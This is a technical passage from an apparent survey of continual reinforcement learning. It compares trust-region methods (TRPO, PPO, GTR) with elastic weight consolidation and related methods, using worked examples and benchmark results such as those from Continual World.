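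The KL-penalty version of PPO comes closer to a trust region, because the curvature of its penalty at the old policy is the Fisher matrix. But the slope of the penalty is zero there, so the penalty takes effect only after the first gradient step in each round has moved the policy. PPO therefore only approximates the effect of a trust region, without computing the matrix.

Lesort's 2020 thesis, which reuses much of the survey's text, correctly names TRPO in the same passage, cites the 2015 paper, and refers to "an estimate of the Fisher information matrix". Lesort still writes that the matrix serves "to improve learning continually", as in EWC, which is true only in a limited sense.

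### What the limit doesn't protect

TRPO measures the KL divergence on the states in the current batch. Suppose the five-room game saves the agent's progress, and every copy of the agent is now in room five. The policy jumps with probability $1/(1+e^{-z})$, where $z = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$. The input is $(1,0)$ in room five and $(1,1)$ in room one. With weights of $(4.6, -4.6)$, the agent jumps 99% of the time in room five and 50% of the time in room one.

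If jumping has a positive advantage in room five, TRPO may raise $w_1$ by 1.42. The probability of jumping in room five rises to 0.998, a change within the KL limit. In room one it rises from 0.50 to 0.81, a KL divergence of 0.23, or 23 times the limit. TRPO accepts the update because the batch contains no states from room one.

Rare states get little protection even when they are in the batch, because the limit applies to the average KL divergence across states. If the agent gets through each room half the time, room five makes up 3% of its visits. If the policy stays the same everywhere else, the KL divergence in room five can reach 0.31, enough to raise an action's probability from 0.50 to 0.84 in one update.

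After each update, the new policy becomes the reference policy for the next. In the one-parameter example, ten full steps in the same direction take $p$ from 0.5 to 0.985. Every step is within the divergence limit of 0.01, but the divergence between the first policy and the last is 1.4. A trust region limits only the change in each update, so over thousands of updates the policy can still move arbitrarily far from where it started.

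A trust region whose reference policy moves with each update suits an agent learning a single game, which has to be able to move far from its early policy. To protect an old skill, the limit would have to apply to the states where the agent used that skill, and the reference would have to stay fixed. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) derives a Fisher penalty from a KL limit on the previous task's behaviour. EWC, described in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2016), penalizes movement away from the weights saved at each change of task. *Trust Region Continual Learning as an Implicit Meta-Learner* (2026) accordingly treats EWC as a trust region around past solutions.

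### When the network's features collapse

In *No Representation, No Trust*, Moalla, Miele and colleagues (2024) asked why PPO's trust region doesn't prevent the collapses that long training can cause. They trained PPO on six Atari games and four simulated robot tasks, all with fixed rules, and used two types of network for the robots.

They focused on the policy network's last hidden layer, which outputs the features used to compute action probabilities. The feature rank, defined here as the number of directions needed to capture 99% of the variation across states, fell in five of the six games and in seven of the eight combinations of robot and network. Training more times on each batch made it fall faster. In three games and three robot tasks, the agent's performance eventually collapsed too.

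The collapsed policies chose almost uniformly among all the actions, with the same probabilities in every state, because nearly all the neurons in the last hidden layer had died, leaving only a constant to determine the output.

PPO's clipping relies on updates for one state having little effect on others, and a collapsed network breaks that assumption. Moalla and colleagues analysed a network with a single working feature. Suppose the feature is 3 in state $x$ and 1 in state $y$, and the same action is good in both, with a starting probability of 0.5. Updates for $x$ stop once the action's probability there reaches 0.6. Updates for $y$ continue until its probability also reaches 0.6, but because they use the same feature, they raise the probability in $x$ to 0.77. The ratio of new to old probability in $x$ is then 1.54 instead of the intended 1.2. If the feature had opposite signs in the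 two states, updates for each state would partly undo those for the other.

Measurements from full-sized agents fit this account. Around a collapse, the probability ratios went far outside the clipping range. Agents with rich features showed no clear link between feature rank and the size of the violations. The collapsing agents also lost plasticity: their policy networks became worse at fitting new targets, so they couldn't recover. Moalla and colleagues say that the causal link holds around the collapse, but not necessarily throughout training.

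Their remedy, proximal feature optimisation (PFO), extends the trust region to the features by penalising the change in the last hidden layer's inputs $\phi$ since the agent collected the batch:

$$L_{\text{PFO}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \big\lVert \phi_\theta(s_t) - \phi_{\text{old}}(s_t) \big\rVert^2\Big]$$

In the two Atari games examined most closely, PFO raised the feature rank, reduced violations of the clipping range and prevented the collapses. Two changes to the Adam optimiser also improved the features but did not prevent every collapse. Sharing layers between the policy and value networks helped in games with frequent rewards but hurt in Gravitar, where rewards are rare.

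The networks in these experiments were small and had no normalisation layers, so larger modern networks may behave differently. PFO is also limited, like the trust region it extends, because its reference is the policy that collected the latest batch.

### When the actions become too predictable

Robots usually need continuous actions, such as how much force to apply at a joint. PPO typically draws each action from a normal distribution whose mean comes from the network and whose standard deviation $\sigma$ it learns separately. If the mean moves by $\Delta\mu$ and $\sigma$ stays fixed, the KL divergence is $\Delta\mu^2 / 2\sigma^2$. With $\delta = 0.01$, the mean can move by at most $0.14\sigma$. If $\sigma$ falls from 1 to 0.1 as the agent grows more certain, each step should therefore move the mean only a tenth as far.

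TRPO makes that adjustment automatically, but PPO with a fixed learning rate doesn't. Grieco and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, PPO's average gradient grows at least in proportion to $1/\sigma$ as $\sigma$ shrinks, and the sharpest curvature of its objective in proportion to $1/\sigma^2$. They checked this on a simulated robot arm by resetting $\sigma$ every 500 rounds of training, and the measurements were close to the predicted rates.

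They returned to the simulated ant on a floor with changing friction that Dohare and colleagues had used to study plasticity loss. Across 100 runs, standard PPO's performance collapsed when $\sigma$ did. Reducing the learning rate in proportion to $\sigma^2$ prevented this, but the reward stayed slightly above 2,000, compared with about 4,000 for the better methods. When they instead made $\sigma$ follow the same course as in an agent with a penalty on large weights, standard PPO performed as well as that agent. When the trained agents acted without randomness, the one that used continual backpropagation as well as the weight penalty scored about 20% lower than either standard PPO with the imposed $\sigma$ or the agent with only the weight penalty.

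Grieco and colleagues' results show that some of the benefit of remedies for plasticity loss on the ant comes from keeping the agent's actions varied. They conclude that $\sigma$ alone can fully explain why the remedies work, which is too strong for plasticity loss in general. Policies for Atari games have no $\sigma$, and the ones that collapsed in the experiments of Moalla and colleagues were almost completely random, whereas a shrinking $\sigma$ would make a policy less random.

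Grieco and colleagues trained an agent to reach targets with a robot arm, then locked one joint and continued training. Resetting $\sigma$ to its starting value let the agent adapt within 100 rounds in simulation. On the physical arm, agents trained with the reset did significantly better than those trained without it.

### A trust region that lets go

If the task changes, the best policy may be far from the current one, and a penalty that keeps growing with distance can hold the agent back. In *Local Guidance, Global Impact*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained PPO on increasingly difficult levels of a space-shooter game. PPO solved each level when trained from scratch, but collapsed when trained on the levels in sequence. Neither repeatedly perturbing the network to restore its capacity nor widening the clipping range prevented the collapse. Before the collapse, the policy was still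 changing a great deal, but the changes did not improve its play.

Liu and colleagues argue that the failure occurs because PPO lacks the directional information in the Fisher matrix. As evidence, they show that two other penalties on policy change, the reverse KL divergence and the Pearson $\chi^2$ divergence, improved learning across levels. But training collapsed with ordinary KL penalties, both at three fixed strengths and with one that weakened over time. For small policy changes, all three divergences have the Fisher matrix as their curvature, up to a constant factor, so the matrix alone can't explain why some penalties worked and others failed.

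Their own method, Gaussian trust region policy optimisation (GTR), adds a penalty that levels off:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(1 - e^{-(r-1)^2}\big)$$

At a ratio of 1.2 the penalty is 0.02, and at a ratio of 3 it is 0.49, close to its maximum of 0.5. The penalty therefore resists small changes but hardly pulls an action's probability back once it has risen a long way. GTR also averages the penalty over several recent versions of the policy, because the version that collected the batch becomes outdated when PPO trains on the same data many times.

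On sequences of simulated robot tasks, GTR outperformed PPO, PPO with a KL penalty and a recent variant of PPO. When the tasks were related, its peak score was up to 25% higher than those of strong baselines. In Craftax, agents trained with GTR learned to open chests and then switched from cautious mining to fighting monsters. Standard PPO discovered chests earlier but kept its old strategy. These results come from three runs per method.

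In the robot experiments, the agent also cycled through four different robots three times, and with GTR most scores rose above their previous best when a robot returned. As with Stream-AC on the changing floor, these scores can't show whether the agent remembered how to control the robot or quickly relearned it.

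## Elastic weight consolidation compared with trust regions

A trust region limits how far each update can move from the current policy, so over many updates an agent can still drift far from an old skill. EWC limits the total drift by saving the agent's weights when it finishes a task, estimating how much each one matters to that task, and penalising later changes to the important ones.

### From Bayes' rule to a penalty

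Kirkpatrick and colleagues derive the penalty from probability theory in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*. Suppose a network has learned task A from data $\mathcal{D}_A$ and now has to learn task B from data $\mathcal{D}_B$. Bayes' rule gives the probability of any setting of the weights $\theta$ in light of both:

$$\log p(\theta \mid \mathcal{D}_A, \mathcal{D}_B) = \log p(\mathcal{D}_B \mid \theta) + \log p(\theta \mid \mathcal{D}_A) - \log p(\mathcal{D}_B \mid \mathcal{D}_A)$$

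The first term on the right is the ordinary training loss on task B with its sign reversed. The last term does not depend on $\theta$, so training can ignore it. The middle term contains all the information the task A data provide about the weights. A learner that stored it exactly could discard the data without losing any of that information, which fits the proof by Sanati and colleagues that exact Bayesian updating does not forget. But nobody can compute this term for a large neural network.

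The Laplace approximation replaces it with a bell curve centred on its peak. Training on task A ended at weights $\theta_A^*$, which should be near a peak, so the slope there is zero and the first term that matters is quadratic:

$$-\log p(\theta \mid \mathcal{D}_A) \approx \tfrac{1}{2} (\theta - \theta_A^*)^\top H (\theta - \theta_A^*) + \text{constant}$$

Here $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives. EWC replaces it with the Fisher matrix times the number of examples in task A. The Fisher matrix needs only first derivatives, never gives a negative curvature, and matches the second derivatives near a good solution. EWC then keeps only the diagonal entries $F_i$, one per weight, and turns the number of examples into an adjustable strength $\lambda$. The loss for task B becomes

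$$L(\theta) = L_B(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2} \sum_i F_i \,\Delta\theta_i^2$$

where $L_B$ is the ordinary loss on task B and $\Delta\theta_i$ is how far weight $i$ has moved since the end of task A. Each weight behaves as if a spring tied it to its old value. Moving a weight by 0.1 costs $0.00125\lambda$ if its Fisher information is 0.25, but only $0.00005\lambda$ if it is 0.01.

*Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning* (2018) derives EWC's penalty without Bayes' rule, by requiring the new model's outputs to stay close to the old model's in KL divergence. TRPO uses the same second-order expansion of the KL divergence, so EWC's penalty is $\lambda$ times an approximate KL divergence between the old policy and the new one.

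EWC depends on penalizing changes to some weights more than others. Kirkpatrick and colleagues trained a network to read handwritten digits, shuffling the pixels in a different fixed order for each task. When the penalty was equally strong for every weight, the network kept much of the first task but could not learn the second properly. With EWC, it learned the second task and still remembered the first.

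### Ten Atari games in sequence

For the reinforcement-learning test, Kirkpatrick and colleagues drew ten Atari games at random from 19 that a deep Q-network can play at human level within 50 million frames. One network played them in random order, staying on each game for a long stretch and returning to games several times. At regular intervals the researchers tested it on all ten games with learning switched off, so the scores measured what it remembered and not how fast it could relearn. They repeated the experiment with ten sets of games and four random seeds for each.

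The agent had to infer which game it was playing. For each game, it kept a simple statistical model of how likely each pixel was to take each value, and it also kept one blank model. It identified the game by finding which model best predicted the recent screens. If the blank model did, the agent treated the game as new and added another blank model. This method is a version of the Forget Me Not algorithm. Telling the agent the true game instead improved its scores only modestly.

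At each switch, the agent estimated the Fisher information from 100 batches in its replay buffer. Once it had played a game for 20 million frames, it added a penalty for that game with $\lambda = 400$.

Each game's score was capped at 1, the human level, so the maximum total for the ten games was 10. With plain training the total stayed below 1, because the agent never learned to play more than one game at a time. With EWC it learned to play several, but it did not match ten separate deep Q-networks. The EWC agent also had help from a separate replay buffer for each game, a small set of game-specific adjustments in every layer, and a network with about four times as many weights as the standard one.

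The researchers suspected that the Fisher estimate caused part of the shortfall, so they added random noise to the weights of an agent trained on a single game. Noise that was largest on the weights with the least Fisher information did less harm than noise spread evenly, so the estimate does identify important weights. Noise confined to weights with no effect according to the estimate should have been harmless, but it hurt the score as much as the noise that was largest on low-Fisher weights. The diagonal estimate therefore leaves some weights that the agent needs free to change.

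### More than two tasks

When a third task arrives, EWC as first described adds a second quadratic penalty, centered on the weights from the end of task B. Huszár (2017), in *On Quadratic Penalties in Elastic Weight Consolidation*, showed that this counts task A twice, because the penalty for task A had already influenced those weights.

For example, suppose a single weight $\theta$ is trained on tasks A, B and C in turn, with losses $\tfrac12\theta^2$, $\tfrac12(\theta-3)^2$ and $\tfrac12(\theta-6)^2$. The total loss is lowest at 3. After task A the weight is 0, and after task B, with a spring of strength 1 to task A's solution, it is 1.5. If task C is then trained with springs of strength 1 to both 0 and 1.5, the weight ends at 2.5, too close to task A's optimum of 0. Huszár's correction uses one spring, tied to the latest weights, whose strength is the sum of the earlier springs' strengths.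 Here that is a spring of strength 2 tied to 1.5, which gives 3. The correction also saves memory, because the agent stores only one set of old weights and one running sum of Fisher values, however many tasks it learns. Huszár notes that tuning $\lambda$ separately for each task can hide the bias.

Schwarz, Luketina and colleagues (2018), in *Progress & Compress*, adopted the single spring and made it fade. Their online EWC multiplies the stored Fisher values by a factor $\gamma$ below 1 before adding those of the latest task:

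$$F^* \leftarrow \gamma F^* + F_{\text{new}}$$

With $\gamma = 0.95$, online EWC reduces the penalty protecting the first of 50 tasks to about 8% of its original strength by the end. When a network learned to recognise the characters of 50 alphabets, one alphabet after another, online EWC was at least as accurate as the original EWC while storing about 450,000 numbers instead of 11 million. The original EWC retained the first task better in a test where a small network moved on before fully learning each task.

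Fading the old penalties matters because they add up and leave less room for new learning. On Atari, a network with EWC that had already learned between one and five games scored only about half as much on a new game as a network trained on that game alone. A network without EWC scored 98% to 125% as much as the single-game network.

Schwarz and colleagues also rescale each task's Fisher matrix to a common size, arguing that more predictable policies have larger Fisher values and would otherwise get more protection. That holds for a continuous policy, where the same shift in the mean changes the action distribution more when $\sigma$ is small. For a policy that chooses between two actions, the effect can reverse because its Fisher information falls as it grows more certain, but rescaling still helps.

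### How to compute the Fisher matrix

EWC remains a common baseline in continual reinforcement learning, as *A Survey of Continual Reinforcement Learning* notes, but papers rarely describe how they compute the Fisher information. The Fisher information is defined as an average of squared gradients over the old inputs and, for each input, over outputs drawn from the network's own predictions. *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning* (van de Ven, 2025) compared five ways researchers compute it, using an image classifier that learned ten kinds of object two at a time.

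| How the Fisher information was computed | Final accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| All old examples, every class weighted by its predicted probability | 84.9% | 972 s |
| The same, with 500 old examples | 84.6% | 668 s |
| All old examples, one class drawn from the predictions | 83.8% | 817 s |
| All old examples, correct class only (the "empirical Fisher") | 83.3% | 817 s |
| Correct class only, squaring the total gradient of each batch of 128 | 83.4% | 667 s |
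| No EWC | 69.5% | 627 s |

The last version of EWC in the table is probably the most widely used, because popular software libraries include it. It is also the crudest, because if two examples in a batch have equal and opposite gradients for a weight, the gradients cancel before the squaring and the weight looks unimportant.

Van de Ven recommends the exact calculation, on fewer examples if necessary. The gap between the exact and empirical versions is only about one and a half standard errors, which is weak evidence for ranking them. But the exact calculation on 500 examples takes no more time than the batched version, so there is little reason not to use it.

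The evidence is clearer that the best $\lambda$ depends on how the Fisher information is computed. On an easier digit task, all five versions of the computation did equally well at their best $\lambda$, but those values differed by orders of magnitude. The value of 400 in the Atari experiment is therefore of little use to anyone who computes the Fisher information differently. A Q-network also outputs values rather than probabilities, so defining its Fisher matrix requires a further assumption.

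### Point by point

TRPO and EWC both use the expression $\tfrac12 \Delta\theta^\top F \Delta\theta$, but they apply it differently.

| | TRPO | EWC |
|---|---|---|
| States behind the Fisher matrix | The latest batch | The finished task |
| Reference point | The policy before this update | The weights at the end of the old task |
| How long the limit lasts | One update | All later training |
| Form | Fixed limit on the KL divergence | Penalty of adjustable strength |
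| Matrix | Full, recomputed at every update | Diagonal, saved once per task |

The states and the reference point determine what each method protects. TRPO keeps the agent's current behaviour from changing abruptly in the situations it is meeting, while EWC protects behaviour in situations it may not meet again for a long time. If EWC saved new weights and a new Fisher matrix after every update and discarded the old ones, its penalty would be a diagonal approximation of the KL penalty in one version of PPO.

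*Trust Region Continual Learning as an Implicit Meta-Learner* treats EWC as a trust region around old solutions, with the constraint moved into the objective as a penalty. This makes a limit and a penalty less different than they look. But a large enough gain on the new task can still outweigh a penalty, and the regions around several old solutions may not overlap with any good solution to the new task. TRPO can't run into the second problem because its region moves with the policy.

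The choice of matrix depends largely on which data are available. TRPO can use the full matrix without storing it, because it still has the current batch. EWC has discarded the old task's data, so it would have to store the full matrix to use it, and that matrix is far too large for most networks.

EWC limits changes to weights that have large values in the old task's Fisher matrix. TRPO uses the current policy's Fisher matrix and takes its largest steps where that matrix is small, even if an old skill depends on those weights.

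### A policy with two weights

A policy might choose between two actions, picking the first with probability $1/(1+e^{-z})$, where $z = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$. The old task has one state, with features $(1,1)$, and the new task has one state, with features $(1,0)$. After the old task, the weights are $(2,2)$, so the policy picks the first action with probability 0.98 in the old state and 0.88 in the new one. If the new task requires a probability of 0.12 in the new state, $w_1$ must be $-2$.

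Every batch now contains only the new state, so the second weight has no effect on the KL divergence measured for the trust region. With a limit of 0.01, the first step can lower $w_1$ by 0.44, and about a dozen steps, each within the limit, take it from 2 to −2. By the end, the probability of the first action in the old state has fallen from 0.98 to 0.5, a KL divergence of 0.60.

For EWC, the full Fisher matrix of the old task gives the penalty

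$$\frac{\lambda}{2} \times 0.0177 \times (\Delta w_1 + \Delta w_2)^2$$

The penalty depends only on the sum of the two weight changes, because the output at the old state depends only on the sum of the weights. As the new task pulls $w_1$ down, the penalty pushes both weights up, and training settles at $(-2, 6)$, which fits both tasks perfectly.

The diagonal version drops the connection between the weights:

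$$\frac{\lambda}{2} \times 0.0177 \times (\Delta w_1^2 + \Delta w_2^2)$$

Now $w_2$ stays at 2, because the new task doesn't depend on it and the penalty is lowest there. Only the first weight can change to fit both tasks. The table shows where training ends if the new task's loss is the KL divergence from its preferred probabilities.

| Method | Final weights | First action, old state | First action, new state |
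|---|---|---|---|
| Trust region only | (−2, 2) | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| Full Fisher penalty | (−2, 6) | 0.98 | 0.12 |
| Diagonal, $\lambda = 1$ | (−1.5, 2) | 0.62 | 0.18 |
| Diagonal, $\lambda = 11$ | (0, 2) | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| Diagonal, $\lambda = 100$ | (1.6, 2) | 0.97 | 0.83 |

The diagonal penalty creates an unnecessary trade-off between the tasks. Real networks have many more weights and so more ways to avoid a conflict, but the diagonal matrix still leaves out any solution that depends on several weights changing together.

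The example also shows why EWC can underestimate the importance of weights when the old policy was confident. For the whole move from $(2,2)$ to $(-2,2)$, the quadratic formula gives a KL divergence of 0.14, less than a quarter of the true 0.60. The empirical Fisher can be even less accurate. If the old data contain only the first action, it is 0.0003, about 55 times smaller than the true Fisher value of 0.0177. *Improved Elastic Weight Consolidation as an Optimization Constraint for Continual Learning* (Wiest, 2026) identifies this as a general flaw. The empirical Fisher weights each old example by the size of its loss gradient, so examples that the network fits well hardly count, although later training can still make the network forget them.

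### Trust regions built from old tasks

Some methods use a trust region that, unlike TRPO's, keeps a memory of earlier tasks. *Natural continual learning* (Kao, Jensen and colleagues, 2021) starts from the problem that even an accurate penalty sets only where the minima of the loss are, not the path training takes to reach them. In the two-weight example with a full Fisher penalty and $\lambda = 1$, ordinary gradient descent lowers $w_1$ much faster than it raises $w_2$, so the old action's probability falls to about 0.76 before it recovers. Kao and colleagues found the same temporary forgetting in a small regression problem. When the loss had more than one minimum, training could also settle in one where the network had permanently forgotten the old task.

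Their method keeps EWC's quadratic penalty and also limits each step by its effect on old tasks:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta \left[ \Lambda^{-1} \nabla \ell_{\text{new}}(\theta) - (\theta - \theta_{\text{old}}) \right]$$

Here $\ell_{\text{new}}$ is the log-probability of the new data, $\eta$ is a learning rate, and $\Lambda$ is the sum of the old tasks' Fisher matrices plus a small constant on the diagonal. This update has the form of TRPO's natural gradient step, with the old tasks' matrix in place of the current one. In the example, the update raises $w_2$ about as fast as it lowers $w_1$, so the old action's probability stays near 0.98 throughout. Kao and colleagues approximate each layer's matrix as a product of two smaller ones, which keeps some of the links between weights that a diagonal matrix would drop. Their method outperformed penalties and projection methods on supervised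 tasks, but they did not test it with reinforcement learning.

*Fisher-Orthogonal Projected Natural Gradient Descent for Continual Learning* (Garg, Kolhe and colleagues, 2026) uses two Fisher matrices. The new task's matrix sets the size of the step, as in TRPO. The old tasks' matrix, along with some stored gradients, removes the part of the step that would interfere with earlier learning. Garg and colleagues point to an earlier method that removed the interfering part without the Fisher matrix and applied the matrix only afterwards, which made performance worse. They tested their method only on image classification.

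*Trust Region Continual Learning as an Implicit Meta-Learner* combines EWC with generated replay. Replay steers training towards weights that suit all the tasks, and EWC keeps it from drifting. The paper applies this to diffusion models, which learn to generate data by removing noise. Their Fisher matrix is close to the outer product of one vector with itself, and storing that vector preserves links between weights that a diagonal approximation loses. (In the two-weight example, the vector would be $(1,1)$.) On ten robot tasks learned from demonstrations, EWC alone did no better than unprotected training, while replay alone averaged 85% success and the combination 88%. When training moved to the tenth task, the combination needed 2 updates to bring the first task back to 90% of its original success, while replay alone needed 8,000.

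*TRGP* (2022) uses "trust region" differently, to mean the set of old tasks most closely related to the new one.

### Complex synapses

EWC has to be told, or has to detect, when a task ends. The complex synapses of Kaplanis and colleagues hold weights near their old values without that signal. They took the design from a model of biological synapses by Marcus Benna and Stefano Fusi, which works like a row of beakers joined by tubes. The liquid in the first beaker is the weight, and learning adds or removes liquid there. The level $h_k$ of each later beaker changes at the rate

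$$\frac{a_k\,(h_{k-1} - h_k) - a_{k+1}\,(h_k - h_{k+1})}{C_k}$$

where $C_k$ is the width of the beaker and $a_k$ the width of the tube that joins it to the one before. Each beaker is twice as wide as the one before and each tube half as wide, so each level changes about four times more slowly. If a weight stays near one value for a long time, the deeper beakers fill to that level, and they pull the weight back when new training moves it.

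Kaplanis and colleagues trained small deep Q-networks alternately on Cart-Pole and on Catcher, a game of catching falling fruit, and emptied the replay buffer at every switch. After training on Catcher, ordinary networks often failed to relearn Cart-Pole at all before the next switch, while the network with complex synapses relearned it quickly every time.

They also removed the replay buffer and trained on one task at a time, using only the latest transition. Ordinary networks could not keep a good Cart-Pole policy at any learning rate tested, while networks with complex synapses learned the task perfectly in most runs. The researchers think this is because a successful agent keeps the pole upright and stops seeing tilted poles, so the network gradually loses its estimates for them. One bad move then leaves the agent in a situation it can no longer handle. In Catcher, the agent keeps seeing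 varied situations, and ordinary networks learned the game without a buffer.

The method stored 30 variables for each weight and made training 1.5 to 2 times slower. In early trials on Atari games, the agents had difficulty matching ordinary deep Q-networks. The chains also treat each weight separately and equally, so in the two-weight example they would pull $w_1$ back towards 2 without raising $w_2$, much as the diagonal penalty does.

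### Limiting outputs instead of weights

An agent's behaviour matters more than the values of its weights, and it depends on them in a highly non-linear way. Behavioural cloning in CLEAR therefore limits changes in the outputs. It computes the KL divergence directly on stored states, whereas EWC only approximates it. In the two-weight example, a single stored state $(1,1)$ with its probability of 0.98 is enough to lead training to $(-2,6)$, and the limit stays accurate however far the weights move. The drawback is that the agent has to store old states.

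Li and Hoiem's 2017 method avoids that problem by comparing old and new outputs on the new task's data. In the alphabet experiment of Schwarz and colleagues, the method did very well for up to about five tasks and then struggled. They also note that it does not carry over directly to reinforcement learning. Progress and Compress also uses a KL term on the new task's states, but only to copy the new policy into its long-term network. It uses online EWC to protect older skills.

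In *Policy Consolidation for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Kaplanis, Shanahan and Clopath (2019) extended the version of PPO with a fixed KL penalty. They describe that penalty as "preventing catastrophic forgetting at a very short timescale", and add reference policies from earlier in training. Their agent acts with one policy network and keeps seven hidden ones in a chain behind it. A KL penalty discourages each network from changing much in one update, and its strength rises fourfold at each level, from 0.5 for the acting policy to 8,192 for the last hidden network. Further KL terms tie each network to its neighbours. The deep networks therefore change slowly and hold the acting policy near its earlier behaviour, without needing task boundaries.

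The researchers switched agents between pairs of similar simulated robot tasks every million steps. Policy consolidation did better on average than every version of PPO they tried, and on a pair of humanoid tasks it was the only method to learn both. On single tasks, which they ran for 20 or 50 million steps, it matched or beat PPO on every one. They also trained agents to wrestle against their own latest version. The final policy-consolidation agents beat almost all their past selves. PPO agents with an adaptive KL penalty or a weak fixed one lost to a significant share of their past selves, and clipped PPO's results fluctuated widely. These comparisons use three runs per method.

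The hidden networks did not preserve old skills. When Kaplanis and colleagues tested them on one humanoid task, all of them, including the slowest, got worse soon after training switched to the other. The researchers suggest that the KL terms match single actions when they should match whole sequences of behaviour. Another likely cause is that the method, like TRPO, measures every KL term on the states the acting policy is currently visiting, even though its reference policies go back much further in training.

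## Continual-learning methods tested on sequences of RL tasks

Average reward doesn't show whether an agent remembered a task or quickly relearned it. Researchers who train agents on sequences of tasks therefore usually report the agent's final performance on every task, how much its performance on each task has dropped since it learned that task, and whether learning earlier tasks helped it learn later ones faster.

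### Performance, forgetting and forward transfer

Let $p_i(t)$ be the agent's success rate on task $i$ after $t$ steps of training. The agent trains on $N$ tasks in turn for $\Delta$ steps each, so training ends at $T = N\Delta$. Average performance $P$ and forgetting $F$ are

$$P = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i(T), \qquad F = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[p_i(i\Delta) - p_i(T)\big]$$

The term $p_i(i\Delta)$ is the success rate on task $i$ at the moment its training stops. Forward transfer compares learning speeds:

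$$FT_i = \frac{A_i - A_i^{b}}{1 - A_i^{b}}$$

Here $A_i$ is the average success rate on task $i$ while the agent trains on it, and $A_i^b$ is the same average for a new agent that learns only task $i$. A positive value means that the earlier tasks helped. The table gives an example with an invented sequence of three tasks.

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success when its training stops | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.87 |
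| Success at the end of the sequence | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 | **0.60** |
| Forgetting | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0 | **0.27** |
| Average success while training on it | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.4 | |
| The same for a new agent | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | |
| Forward transfer | 0 | 0.4 | −0.5 | **−0.03** |

The average transfer is close to zero only because a large gain on task 2 and a large loss on task 3 cancel out. Transfer also can't exceed 1 but can fall far below −1. For example, an agent that never succeeds at a task on which a new agent averages a success rate of 0.8 has a transfer of −4.

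Papers compute these numbers differently. The last task can't have been forgotten yet, so *A Survey of Continual Reinforcement Learning* averages forgetting over the other tasks, which would give 0.4 here instead of 0.27. Some researchers measure forward transfer as success on a task before any training on it, which is a different quantity.

### Continual World

*Continual World* (Wołczyk, Pascanu and colleagues, 2021) is the most widely used test of this kind for robot control. It uses ten tasks from Meta-World, a set of 50 in which a simulated robot arm handles everyday objects. The ten include using a hammer, closing a tap, putting an object on a shelf and unplugging a peg. The agent observes 12 numbers giving the positions of the gripper, the objects and the goal, and it outputs four numbers that move the arm and the gripper. It trains on each task for a million steps, and the main sequence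 runs through the ten tasks twice, for 20 million steps in total.

The agent is SAC with a separate output layer, or head, for each task. When the task changes, it empties its replay buffer and takes random actions for the first 10,000 steps. Wołczyk and colleagues applied most of the continual-learning methods only to the actor. The critic is needed only during training, so it can safely forget old tasks.

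The table shows their results for the 20-task sequence, averaged over 20 random seeds. The last column is the sum of performance and forgetting, which gives the average success rate just after learning each task.

| Method | Performance | Forgetting | Forward transfer | Success just after learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning (no protection) | 0.05 | 0.73 | 0.20 | 0.78 |
| Equal penalty on all weights | 0.43 | 0.02 | −0.71 | 0.45 |
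| EWC | 0.60 | 0.02 | −0.17 | 0.62 |
| PackNet | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.80 |
| A-GEM | 0.07 | 0.71 | 0.13 | 0.78 |
| Replay of all past data | 0.12 | 0.07 | −1.34 | 0.19 |

Fine-tuning learned most tasks and then forgot nearly all of them. Its final score of 0.05 is what an agent would get if it could do only the last of the 20 tasks. EWC forgot very little, but it also learned less because its penalties slowed learning on later tasks. Replay had low forgetting because it never learned most of the tasks.

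Joint training on all the tasks scored 0.51, or 0.65 when Wołczyk and colleagues rescaled each task's rewards to a common size. PackNet scored higher, even though joint training is supposed to be an approximate upper bound. They suggest that joint training does poorly on tasks whose rewards differ in scale, a problem that learning one task at a time avoids.

Transfer did not improve when agents met the same tasks a second time. Fine-tuning's transfer fell from 0.32 on the first ten tasks to 0.08 when those tasks were repeated, and PackNet's fell from 0.21 to 0.17. The training setup is part of the cause. When Wołczyk and colleagues trained an agent twice in a row on the same task, transfer in the second round averaged only 0.38. With a single head, it rose to 0.58 if the agent kept its replay buffer and to 0.61 if it explored with its current policy instead of at random.

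### How PackNet and progressive networks set weights apart

PackNet, which Arun Mallya and Svetlana Lazebnik designed for image classifiers, divides a single network among the tasks. For each task, it goes through these steps:

1. Train all the weights that no earlier task has claimed.
2. Keep the most important of them, which in the 20-task sequence means 5% of the network, and prune the rest.
3. Retrain the kept weights on data already collected, for 100,000 steps, to repair the damage from pruning.
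4. Freeze the kept weights and release the others for the next task.

Later tasks can use the frozen weights but can't change them. To return to an old task, the agent applies a mask that switches off every weight added since. This resembles an EWC penalty that is infinitely strong on the frozen weights and zero on all others.

PackNet keeps the network the same size, but the free capacity runs out. If each task takes 5% of the weights, half are frozen after ten tasks and all after twenty. PackNet therefore requires the number of tasks in advance. It also uses new capacity when a task it has already learned returns, and it needs a task label to pick the mask.

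Progressive networks avoid running out of capacity by growing. Andrei Rusu and colleagues introduced them in 2016 for reinforcement learning. Each new task gets its own network, called a column, while the earlier columns stay frozen and pass their features across:

$$h^{(k)}_{\ell} = f\Big(W^{(k)}_{\ell}\, h^{(k)}_{\ell-1} + \sum_{j<k} U^{(k:j)}_{\ell}\, h^{(j)}_{\ell-1}\Big)$$

Here $h^{(k)}_{\ell}$ is the output of layer $\ell$ in the column for task $k$, $W$ holds the column's own weights, and $U$ holds the connections from older columns. The new column can learn to ignore features that don't help. The network grows quickly, because 20 tasks need 20 columns and 190 sets of connections between columns at each layer.

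### Why keeping everything failed

The result for replay is surprising because replay is one of the strongest methods for image classifiers, and CLEAR had relied on it to prevent forgetting in 3D games. Here the agent ended at 0.12, even though it could store all 20 million transitions and trained on batches four times the usual size.

Old data crowd out new data when the agent samples the buffer uniformly. During the 20th task, on average only about 13 of the 512 transitions in each batch (2.5%) would come from that task, while the other agents train on 128 transitions from the current task at every update. Larger batches helped, which fits this explanation. CLEAR avoids the problem by filling half of each batch with new data.

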